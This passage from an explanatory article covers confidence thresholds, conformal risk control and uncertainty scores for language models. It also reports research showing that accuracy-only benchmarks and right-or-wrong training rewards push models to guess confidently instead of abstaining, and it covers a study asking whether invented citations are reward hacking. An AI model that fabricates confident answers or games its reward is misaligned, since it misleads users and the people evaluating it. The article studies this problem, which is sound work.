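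The experiments used seven small open models and split the questions at random into held-out and test halves 100 times. Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of questions wrong on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. With a target error rate of 10%, it answered 87% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 66% and got 4.4% of those wrong. With Hoeffding's bound, a simpler but looser formula, it answered 45% at the 5% target, and 19 of the 100 splits had no acceptable threshold.

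Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of the questions wrong, never reached the 5% target. The larger Vicuna-13B reached it in 14 of 100 splits, but its error rate on the test questions in those splits averaged 5.5%. This kind of bound limits how often the whole procedure yields a bad threshold, but it doesn't guarantee that most of the thresholds that pass are good. When few thresholds pass, many of those that do may have passed because of a lucky sample.

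Dong and Shinnou's theorem also does not cover their experiments. The theorem divides the allowed chance of failure among thresholds fixed in advance, but the experiments try every observed score as a threshold and allow each one the full chance of failure. They justify this with a rule that tests candidates in a set order, but such a rule must stop at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues. The measured results are still encouraging.

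### Conformal risk control

Another family of methods gives a weaker guarantee but withholds fewer answers. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) guarantees that the average loss stays within a target, averaging over random draws of both the held-out sample and the next case. An unlucky held-out sample can therefore produce a threshold whose loss exceeds the target, as long as lower losses from other samples offset it.

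Their method adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the n held-out ones and picks the least cautious setting at which the average is still within the target. For a loss between 0 and 1, the condition is

(sum of the held-out losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The proof requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of a tumour that a program fails to mark meets this condition, because marking more of the image can't increase it. In a test on images of growths in the gut, with a target of 10%, the program missed an average of 9.9%.

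The error rate among answers given (the selective risk), however, can rise as the threshold rises. In the ten-digit table, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.93 withholds a correct answer and increases the selective risk from 20% to 25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method may miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to cases where adding or removing one labelled example barely changes the resulting loss. The operator estimates the size of that change by resampling the labelled data, then lowers the target loss by the same amount. In a test with 1,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and a target of 90% accuracy, the estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just under 90% without the correction and just over 90% with it,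 while a method that bounds the risk with high probability was far more cautious. Angelopoulos leaves a proof that the resampling estimate is reliable to future work.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct a case with 25 held-out examples in which choosing the loosest threshold that passes, with a small safety margin but no proper bound, gives an error rate of 20.8%, slightly above the 20% target. To avoid this, they start from a threshold already certified on separate data and lower it only by a limited amount.

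The correction can make a model withhold many answers unnecessarily. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B answered nearly every question under the uncorrected rule with 16% errors, within the 20% target. Under the corrected rule, it answered 78% with 8% errors. Methods that bound each candidate threshold kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons. For an operator with at least a few hundred labelled cases, the step-by-step procedure with a short list of candidates looks like the better default.

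### What the guarantee assumes

All these results assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones. More precisely, the cases must be exchangeable, which means that reordering the held-out and future cases together wouldn't change their joint probability. Cases drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. The model and its settings must also stay fixed, so a bank that updates its digit reader has to choose the threshold again.

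The guarantee also depends on the rule used to decide which held-out answers were right. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or more. Their bound limits how often answers fail this test, but a false answer worded much like the true one would pass.

The guarantee can fail when the inputs change, as with the bank's later batch, which has more worn and smudged digits. There may be no visible sign of the failure, because the cheque reader keeps giving confident answers. The original held-out sample can't reveal the problem, so the bank would have to keep labelling some of the new cheques to detect it.

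## Where confidence comes from and which errors it misses

The procedures for choosing a threshold assume that a confidence score is already available, but scores differ in how much computation they need and which errors they reveal.

### Scores from a classifier

The top softmax share requires no extra computation because the classifier already produces it. Temperature scaling adjusts the share after training by dividing all the raw scores by one constant, τ. An engineer chooses the τ that best matches confidence to accuracy on labelled examples.

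*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives the version for two categories, in which the probability becomes σ(h/τ). Here h is the raw score, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A larger h still gives a larger probability, so the inputs keep their order.

With ten digits, setting τ to 3 lowers confidence on the smudged 4 from 52% to 28% and on the K from 79% to 26%, so the K now has the lower confidence. Its confidence falls further because dividing by τ narrows the top digit's lead over all nine others, while the smudged 4 had only one other digit close behind. The change in order helps here, but it doesn't in every case.

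An ensemble is a group of classifiers that do the same task, usually networks that start training from different random settings. Averaging their shares lowers the top share when they disagree. Suppose each of five networks gives the K a 79% share for one digit, but that digit is "4" for two of them and "7", "2" and "1" for the others. The average share for "4" is then 33%. On a crisp 4 all five agree, and the average stays near 100%. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network by running it several times, each time with a different random part switched off. Neither method helps much if every copy has learned the same mistake from the same data.

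### Scores from a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary for each token. The confidence score that takes the least computation is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Another score is the entropy at each token, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

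Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared such scores on twelve open models that answer questions about images. The highest entropy of any token generally ranked short answers better than the average did, since the doubt often sits in one place, such as a surname. The sampling temperature, a constant that divides the raw scores as the model writes, mattered more. At the low setting of 0.1 that produced the answers, nearly all the probability piled up on the top token. A second pass at 1.0, used only to measure entropy, raised the ranking score on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75. (This is Galil and colleagues' ranking measure, usually called AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance.)

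Token probabilities also mix up doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A model may split its probability between "Ennio Morricone" and "It was Morricone" without any doubt about who the composer was. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, addresses this by grouping sampled answers by meaning. Suppose a model answers the question "Who composed the score of The Mission?" ten times, wording every answer differently:

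| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ennio Morricone | 6 | 0.6 |
| James Horner | 3 | 0.3 |
| Hans Zimmer | 1 | 0.1 |

A second program compares the answers in pairs and groups two together only if each implies the other. "Ennio Morricone" implies "an Italian composer", but not the reverse, so those two answers would stay in separate groups. The entropy of the groups is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten named different people. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would give 2.30 even though six of them name the same man.

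Zhang and colleagues count answers this way, while Seifi and colleagues weight each answer by its probability. A variant called kernel language entropy replaces the all-or-nothing groups with graded links between answers, which helps when samples are spread across many groups.

Two other methods have the model judge an answer it has already written. In P(True), the model reads a prompt containing the question and its answer, and judges whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.54 and "False" has 0.18, the score is 0.75. P(True) requires token probabilities, which some companies do not give to users of their models.

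Stated confidence requires only the model's text output. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, asks for a number from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". Seifi and colleagues found stated confidence almost useless on their models because 81% of the readable replies gave the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong, and larger models did no better.

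Mbacke and colleagues' method finds the questions in a labelled set that are most similar to the current one and checks how often the model answered them correctly. A small classifier then combines this record with the usual confidence scores to estimate the probability that the new answer is right. In their tests, this consistently worked better than the scores alone. An operator who has labelled cases for choosing a threshold can set some aside for this method, but the guarantee no longer holds if the same cases are used for both.

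### What the extra computation buys

Seifi and colleagues measured cost in passes through the model, counting the one that writes the answer. The ranking scores below are averages over the twelve models:

| Score | Passes | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy, measured at temperature 1.0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
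| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Token entropy works well on short answers and uses a fifth of the compute that sampling does, but it fails on long answers, where correctness doesn't depend on any single token. P(True) improves with model size, from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while kernel language entropy stays about the same. Asking a large model one extra question may therefore work as well as sampling ten extra answers.

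Sampling looks better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on general-knowledge questions. At the same coverage, 59% of the answers withheld by average log-probability were wrong, compared with 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy. Question type probably explains part of the difference from Seifi and colleagues' results. Many of their short questions were multiple-choice, and on one such test ten samples fell into only 1.4 groups on average, which leaves semantic entropy little to measure.

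Combining scores also helped. Seifi and colleagues used token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. They also flagged any question on which the model replied "UNKNOWN" when given that option in a separate prompt. The combination raised the average ranking score to 0.79 with three passes, compared with 0.74 for the best single method, which used eleven passes.

Even the best confidence scores lead to far fewer answers than the error limit allows. When at most 20% of the answers given could be wrong, the best single method answered 51% of the short questions. The models got 62% of all the short questions right, so with a perfect ranking they could have answered 78%, giving 62 right answers and 15 or 16 wrong ones per 100 questions. Recalibrating the scores did not close this gap.

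A system can also estimate its chances before it attempts an answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide whether it could solve a maths problem or should pass it to a stronger model. On a measure of how well each method sorted the problems, where 1 is perfect, the trained model scored 0.80. Agreement among five full answers scored 0.78, semantic entropy 0.75, and untrained methods that used only the question 0.57 at most. The trained model used about 151 tokens to decide, without attempting a solution.

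### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations h by learned weights w, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability, σ(w·h + b). Training a probe requires answers that someone has labeled right or wrong, but running it adds almost no computation.

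In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Another model checked each item by web search and labeled it as supported or not. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had a ranking score of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the score to 0.90.

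The labels were noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, and the labelling program caught 81% of the errors that the researchers had planted in text from Wikipedia. Because the probes look for invented items, they can also miss a false link between two real ones, such as a real composer credited with someone else's film. With false alarms on 10% of the sound items, the best probes catch about 70% of the invented ones. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop answers midway, reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

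Other work on activations suggests how invented answers arise. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced features, patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that when a user asks a question, features leading to a "can't answer" reply are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

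The researchers then switched on the familiarity features while the model processed the Batkin question, and it replied that he plays chess. They think a similar misfire can cause ordinary invented answers. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model has not learned the fact in question, and the model then produces a plausible guess. Changing the features changed the answer, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from a few examples in one model. Obeso and colleagues cite similar findings by Ferrando and colleagues. Familiarity with a name is only a rough sign of knowing a particular fact about it, so the risk is probably greatest for people and works that are only somewhat well known.

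### Errors that no threshold catches

A threshold removes an error only if the error scores lower than the answers worth keeping. The K at 79% does not score lower, and neither do many false answers from language models. LLaDA is a language model that fills in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. On TriviaQA, its average confidence was 0.951 when it was right and 0.950 when it was wrong, so any threshold on that score amounts to abstaining at random.

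*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026), which reports those figures, also examines what happens when a model answers the same question three times. Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model replied "baseball" every time, although he is a footballer. The paper calls an error a "Ghost" if most of the samples repeat the same wrong answer. Across four models and three sets of questions, Ghosts made up 16% to 77% of the questions on which all three samples were wrong. Disagreement among the samples separated Ghosts from correct answers with a ranking score of only 0.34 to 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for other errors.

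Darshan and colleagues point out that their definition of Ghosts partly creates the gap, because they used agreement both to identify Ghosts and to try to detect them. When they kept the same groups but instead measured how much the full replies varied in wording or meaning, the gap shrank but remained in all twelve tests.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used a stricter test. They counted an error as self-consistent only if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or became slightly more so. The table gives the range of ranking scores over four models and two sets of questions:

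| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, tested on the kind of questions it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on a different set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than chance here because some correct answers vary a little from sample to sample, while these errors hardly vary at all. It therefore assigns the errors higher confidence than those correct answers.

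Using a different model may solve this problem, but drawing more samples from the same model does not. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues passed each answer through a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations as well. Combining the two probes raised the scores for detecting self-consistent errors on familiar kinds of questions from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. An error that both models learned from the same popular misconception could still go undetected. For errors that come from false knowledge, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends comparing the answer with outside evidence as the most direct check.

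Drift also causes confident errors. Sometimes the inputs change, as when the bank's cheques become more worn. A good confidence score may then fall along with accuracy, which raises the abstention rate and warns the bank. In other cases the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. If a government raises a benefit rate, a model trained before the change gives the old answer with the same confidence as before. It can't detect the change unless it receives newer information.

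The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found this problem when its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. According to its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. To catch such errors, the operator needs dated sources and regular checks against up-to-date answers, not a confidence threshold.

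### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

A threshold can improve a system's average accuracy while making its answers less accurate for some of the people it serves. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, each with a misleading cue that usually goes with a certain label. They divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, trained standard classifiers, and tracked each group's accuracy as the threshold rose. Average accuracy improved on all five, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy fared differently:

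| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as abstention increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour in photographs | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung on X-rays | chest tube or other device | mixed |
| CivilComments | toxic online comments | mention of Christianity | mixed |
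| MultiNLI | whether one sentence implies another | negation words | rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, lowering average coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Jones and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout.

In the X-ray case, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to use the tube as a sign of fluid. A patient with fluid but no tube then gets a confident "no fluid", although this is the patient who may still need a diagnosis.

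Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which equals the system's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. A threshold removes the cases with margins near zero, whether positive or negative. Suppose a group's margins form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system abstains whenever confidence is below 1. If the group starts at 90% accuracy, most of the curve is above zero, and the threshold removes nearly all of the thin tail of errors. Accuracy rises to 98%. If the group starts at 40%, the peak is below zero and the right answers are in the thinner tail. The threshold then removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 32%. The system also answers 33% of the cases in this group, compared with 62% in the first.

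Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric curves of this general kind, raising the threshold steadily increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. Lopsided curves can behave differently, which may be why three of the datasets gave mixed results.

Every higher threshold makes the 40% group's remaining answers less accurate, so setting a separate threshold for each group would not help it, and the classifier itself has to change. Jones and colleagues tried group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Before any abstention, accuracy was much more similar across groups. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

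Group DRO requires group labels for the training data, and an organisation may not have them or may not know which groups matter. The organisation can still label a test sample by group and draw a separate risk-coverage curve for each group. Small groups need to be oversampled, because the classifier may answer only a handful of their cases when the threshold is high.

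## Why accuracy-only scores reward guessing

Probes, repeated sampling and follow-up questions can identify many of a language model's doubtful answers, yet models often give those answers without expressing doubt. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. All three answered incorrectly, and none abstained. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

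Researchers call plausible, confident falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put part of the blame on the way developers score their models. Most tests report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right. The argument has five steps:

1. Accuracy gives an abstention zero points, the same as a wrong answer.
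2. An answer with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".
3. Most prominent tests of language models use accuracy or something close to it.
4. Developers select and tune their models on those scores.
5. Development therefore favours models that guess.

Steps 1 and 2 are arithmetic, and anyone can check step 3 by reading the rules of the tests. Step 4 is a claim about what happens inside companies, and it has the least direct evidence.

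### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Accuracy scoring has no penalty for errors (L = 0), so an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns none. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under accuracy-only scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. They assume a finite list of plausible answers, at least one of which the grader accepts. Some answer on the list must then have a probability above zero of being accepted, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't require calibrated confidence or a good ranking. A model that only maximises accuracy therefore doesn't need a confidence score to decide whether to answer.

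OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 27 right, and a model that admits it doesn't know would get none. The other 9,973 or so wrong guesses don't lower the first model's score. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing can expect to score 25% by guessing.

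Automated grading can make a guess worth even more. Many tests use a second language model to judge answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that these judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. If a judge accepted one wrong answer in twenty, even a guess that was certain to be wrong would earn 0.05 points on average.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with two small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers nearly all of them, while GPT-5-thinking-mini abstains on about half. The last two rows of the table give both models' scores per 100 questions, first by accuracy and then with a one-point penalty for each error.

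| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points with L = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Points with L = 1 | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores 2 points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it scores 47 points lower when each wrong answer loses L = 1 point. Per 100 questions, it gives 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. GPT-5-thinking-mini still answers too often for L = 1. It gets 26 of its 48 answers wrong and scores −4, while a program that abstained on every question would score zero.

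The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the table can't show what o4-mini would have scored if it had abstained more. Kalai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of guessing when they reran the GPT-5 model and told it that only right answers count. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, which is nearly ten new errors for each extra right answer.

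### What the main benchmarks reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards, which together use ten different benchmarks. Stanford's HELM Capabilities combines five existing benchmarks and the Open LLM Leaderboard combines six, with three in common. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on one benchmark that its own creators built.

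| Benchmark | What it tests | Leaderboard | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science | HELM, Open LLM | none |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | HELM, Open LLM | none |
| IFEval | following detailed instructions | HELM, Open LLM | none |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | HELM | none |
| WildBench | replies to real users' chats | HELM | partial |
| BBH | 23 varied hard tasks | Open LLM | none |
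| MATH, level 5 | competition mathematics | Open LLM | none |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | Open LLM | none |
| SWE-bench | repairing software | its own | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions from dozens of fields | its own | none |

Even WildBench, the one exception, may favour a guess. Its judge, a language model, grades each reply from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" would probably score lower than a fair reply with factual errors.

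Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error for each model, but this does not solve the problem. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score while giving its users only false answers.

Kalai and colleagues picked these leaderboards for their influence, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for all tests of language models. HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, and some of them accept "I don't know". One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds four benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining and that long dominated the leaderboards: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

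The survey dates from June 2025, and scoring has changed a little since then. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of a widely used index that combines nine evaluations. The index gives 5% of its weight to how rarely a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained, as measured on the AA-Omniscience test. Accuracy on the same test gets 10%, and four other evaluations that count only correct solutions get 45% between them. Another 5% comes from office tasks on which a model gets no credit if it breaks a rule. But it also gets none if it leaves the task untouched, so a risky attempt can't score worse than not trying.

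### Do the scores shape the models?

Kalai and colleagues give only indirect evidence that developers optimise these scores. They point out that Google reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, among others, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that OpenAI has published results on many of the same benchmarks. This shows that companies advertise the scores, but not how much the scores matter when a company chooses its training data, its methods or the version it will release. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers in effect optimise scores at all these stages, and they may know this from experience, but they present no measurements. Accuracy on a single test evidently isn't the only thing that decides a release, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

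*The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes two ways a score can affect a model. A developer can compare finished models and release the one with the highest score, or use right-or-wrong grading as the reward during training. Direct evidence of how developers choose between finished models would have to come from company records of which candidates lost and why. Kalai and colleagues do show that accuracy scores create pressure against abstaining. A simple check that made four leading models abstain when two of their own answers disagreed cut errors but lowered accuracy on all four.

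In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two small open models on factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Their training method has the model answer each question several times and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose that one of eight replies is right, three are wrong and four are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, and errors and abstentions fall below it by the same amount, so training discourages both equally and makes the right answer more likely. If none of the eight replies is right, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

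Before this training, the models had instructions to abstain when unsure. Training eliminated abstention in both:

| Model | Stage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | before | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | after | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | before | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | after | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |

Abstention also fell to zero on three other sets of questions not used in training. Wrong answers became more common for Qwen on all four sets and less common for Llama on all four. Llama had seldom abstained before training, so few abstentions could become errors, and it learned to answer many more questions correctly. Rewarding accuracy alone therefore removes abstention, but whether users see more false answers depends on how often the model abstained before and how much it learns.

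Gao and colleagues also trained the same models to imitate correct answers. Abstention again fell to zero, although this training didn't reward lucky guesses. The examples never included "I don't know". Rewarding guesses is therefore only one way that training can eliminate abstention.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar loss in mathematics. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems with a reward for correct answers, then gave them problems with no solution, such as one that didn't specify where a run of consecutive numbers begins. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Training cut the rate of these replies, in some cases by 80% or more, and afterwards no model gave them on more than 2% of the unsolvable competition problems. The rate also fell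 on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, even though the training covered only mathematics.

These experiments show that a right-or-wrong reward can produce a model that always guesses. But they used models with at most 8 billion parameters and a single reward, while companies train much larger models with many rewards at once. We can only infer how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from right-or-wrong rewards.

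### Errors from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of many false answers to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the text contains no falsehoods. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to classify them, by labeling a statement valid when its probability is above a certain cutoff. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. A model can learn to tell correct spellings from wrong ones because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never read a person's birthday can't tell the true date from 364 false ones.

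For arbitrary facts like these, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it is asked for. The bound builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953: the share of items that occur once in a sample is close to the probability that the next item will be entirely new. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the answer to an unseen question as if someone drew it at random after training had ended, which no training method could anticipate. With at least 99% probability,

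error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. With s = 20%, m = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the bound is about 18%. With only a million examples it drops to about 8%.

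The last term, δ, shows why scoring is a separate cause. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because δ is then large. Pretraining keeps δ small because it trains the model to match the text. Later training doesn't have this constraint, so it could teach the model to abstain instead of inventing birthdays, but accuracy gives no credit for abstaining.

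### Objections to the incentive explanation

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can only continue a text plausibly. In their view, it cannot withhold an answer and has no internal sign that a fact is missing, so better incentives could change its style but not the cause of its errors. They argue that only an outside program that checks claims against a trusted store of facts could address that cause.

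But "I don't know" is also a plausible continuation, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write it. Their claim that a model can't learn when to write it is harder to defend, because probes find signs of likely error in a model's activations. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then got the same questions again with the option to abstain. After accounting for each question's difficulty and content, the study concludes that the models' confidence drives their decisions to abstain. Rewards also affect when models abstain. When Shi and colleagues made a tenth of the training problems unsolvable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, three of their four models declined 73% to 90% of the unsolvable test problems. Ackermann and Emanuilov's doubt that incentives can remove every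 error is better supported, because a model can repeat a false answer with complete confidence.

Users often want a best guess. Someone trying to remember a film title may welcome a suggestion with a 30% chance of being right, because a wrong one wastes only a few seconds. This is consistent with the incentive argument, because L is close to zero for a user who loses almost nothing from an error. But the same model also answers questions about how many people a lift can carry, and a test that sets L to zero for every question rewards guessing in both cases. Accuracy also gives "possibly *Vertigo*" and "*Vertigo*" the same point, although the first is more useful to someone deciding whether to check. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely mention how sure they want a model to be, so a good model would have to judge the stakes from the question.

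A related objection is that people prefer confident answers, so companies would build confident models whatever the benchmarks measured. Wei Xing, commenting on OpenAI's argument, writes that users want "confident answers to any question" and that confident guessing also takes less computation. Human preferences can affect training directly, because many developers use a reward model, a program trained on people's ratings to predict which replies they will like. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that if a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident replies, training will lead to detailed fabrications, and that using language models as judges makes this worse.

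Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested part of this idea with 900 questions and twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before the later training stages to 56.7% after them. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on features such as the number of citations, but not whether the sources existed. It preferred the fully trained models' output 86% of the time, because they cited more. But fabrication didn't rise most where Naboulsi had predicted, and the models may just have been following the request for sources. Naboulsi concludes that rewards causing fake citations is "possibly, but not proven", and that a proof would require changing the reward during training, as Gao and colleagues did for short factual answers.

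If people's preferences also encourage guessing, that would be an additional cause and wouldn't refute the argument about accuracy. But it would weaken the case that new scoring would solve the problem, since a company might still lose customers by releasing a model that abstains more.

Tests that measure hallucination already exist, but abstaining lowers the score on all the other tests. Suppose a developer averages nine accuracy benchmarks and one that deducts a point for each wrong answer (L = 1). A new version of the model abstains on 20% of questions, where its guesses would have been right 30% of the time. It loses 6 points on each accuracy test. On the tenth test it gains 8, because it avoids 14 errors and gives up 6 right answers per 100 questions. Its average therefore falls by 4.6 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of Kalai and colleagues' paper, contrasts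 this with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one extra test can fix because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score. A developer who looks at the hallucination result separately can still act on it, so the existing tests may have more influence than an average suggests.

Greater accuracy and web search could also make the problem smaller. A model that gets 95% of questions right can't give false answers to more than 5%, however freely it guesses. OpenAI reports that some models get close to 100% on SimpleQA, but says accuracy will always fall short of that on real questions, because some ask for information that nobody has published or are too ambiguous to answer. Better search means a model has to guess less often, but it doesn't reduce the reward for guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that when a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores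 at least as well as "I don't know". *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes the same point about training, where a right-or-wrong reward doesn't teach a model that searches the web when to abstain. Naboulsi cites a 2025 evaluation of commercial legal research tools that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33%, even though the tools searched a database of cases before answering.

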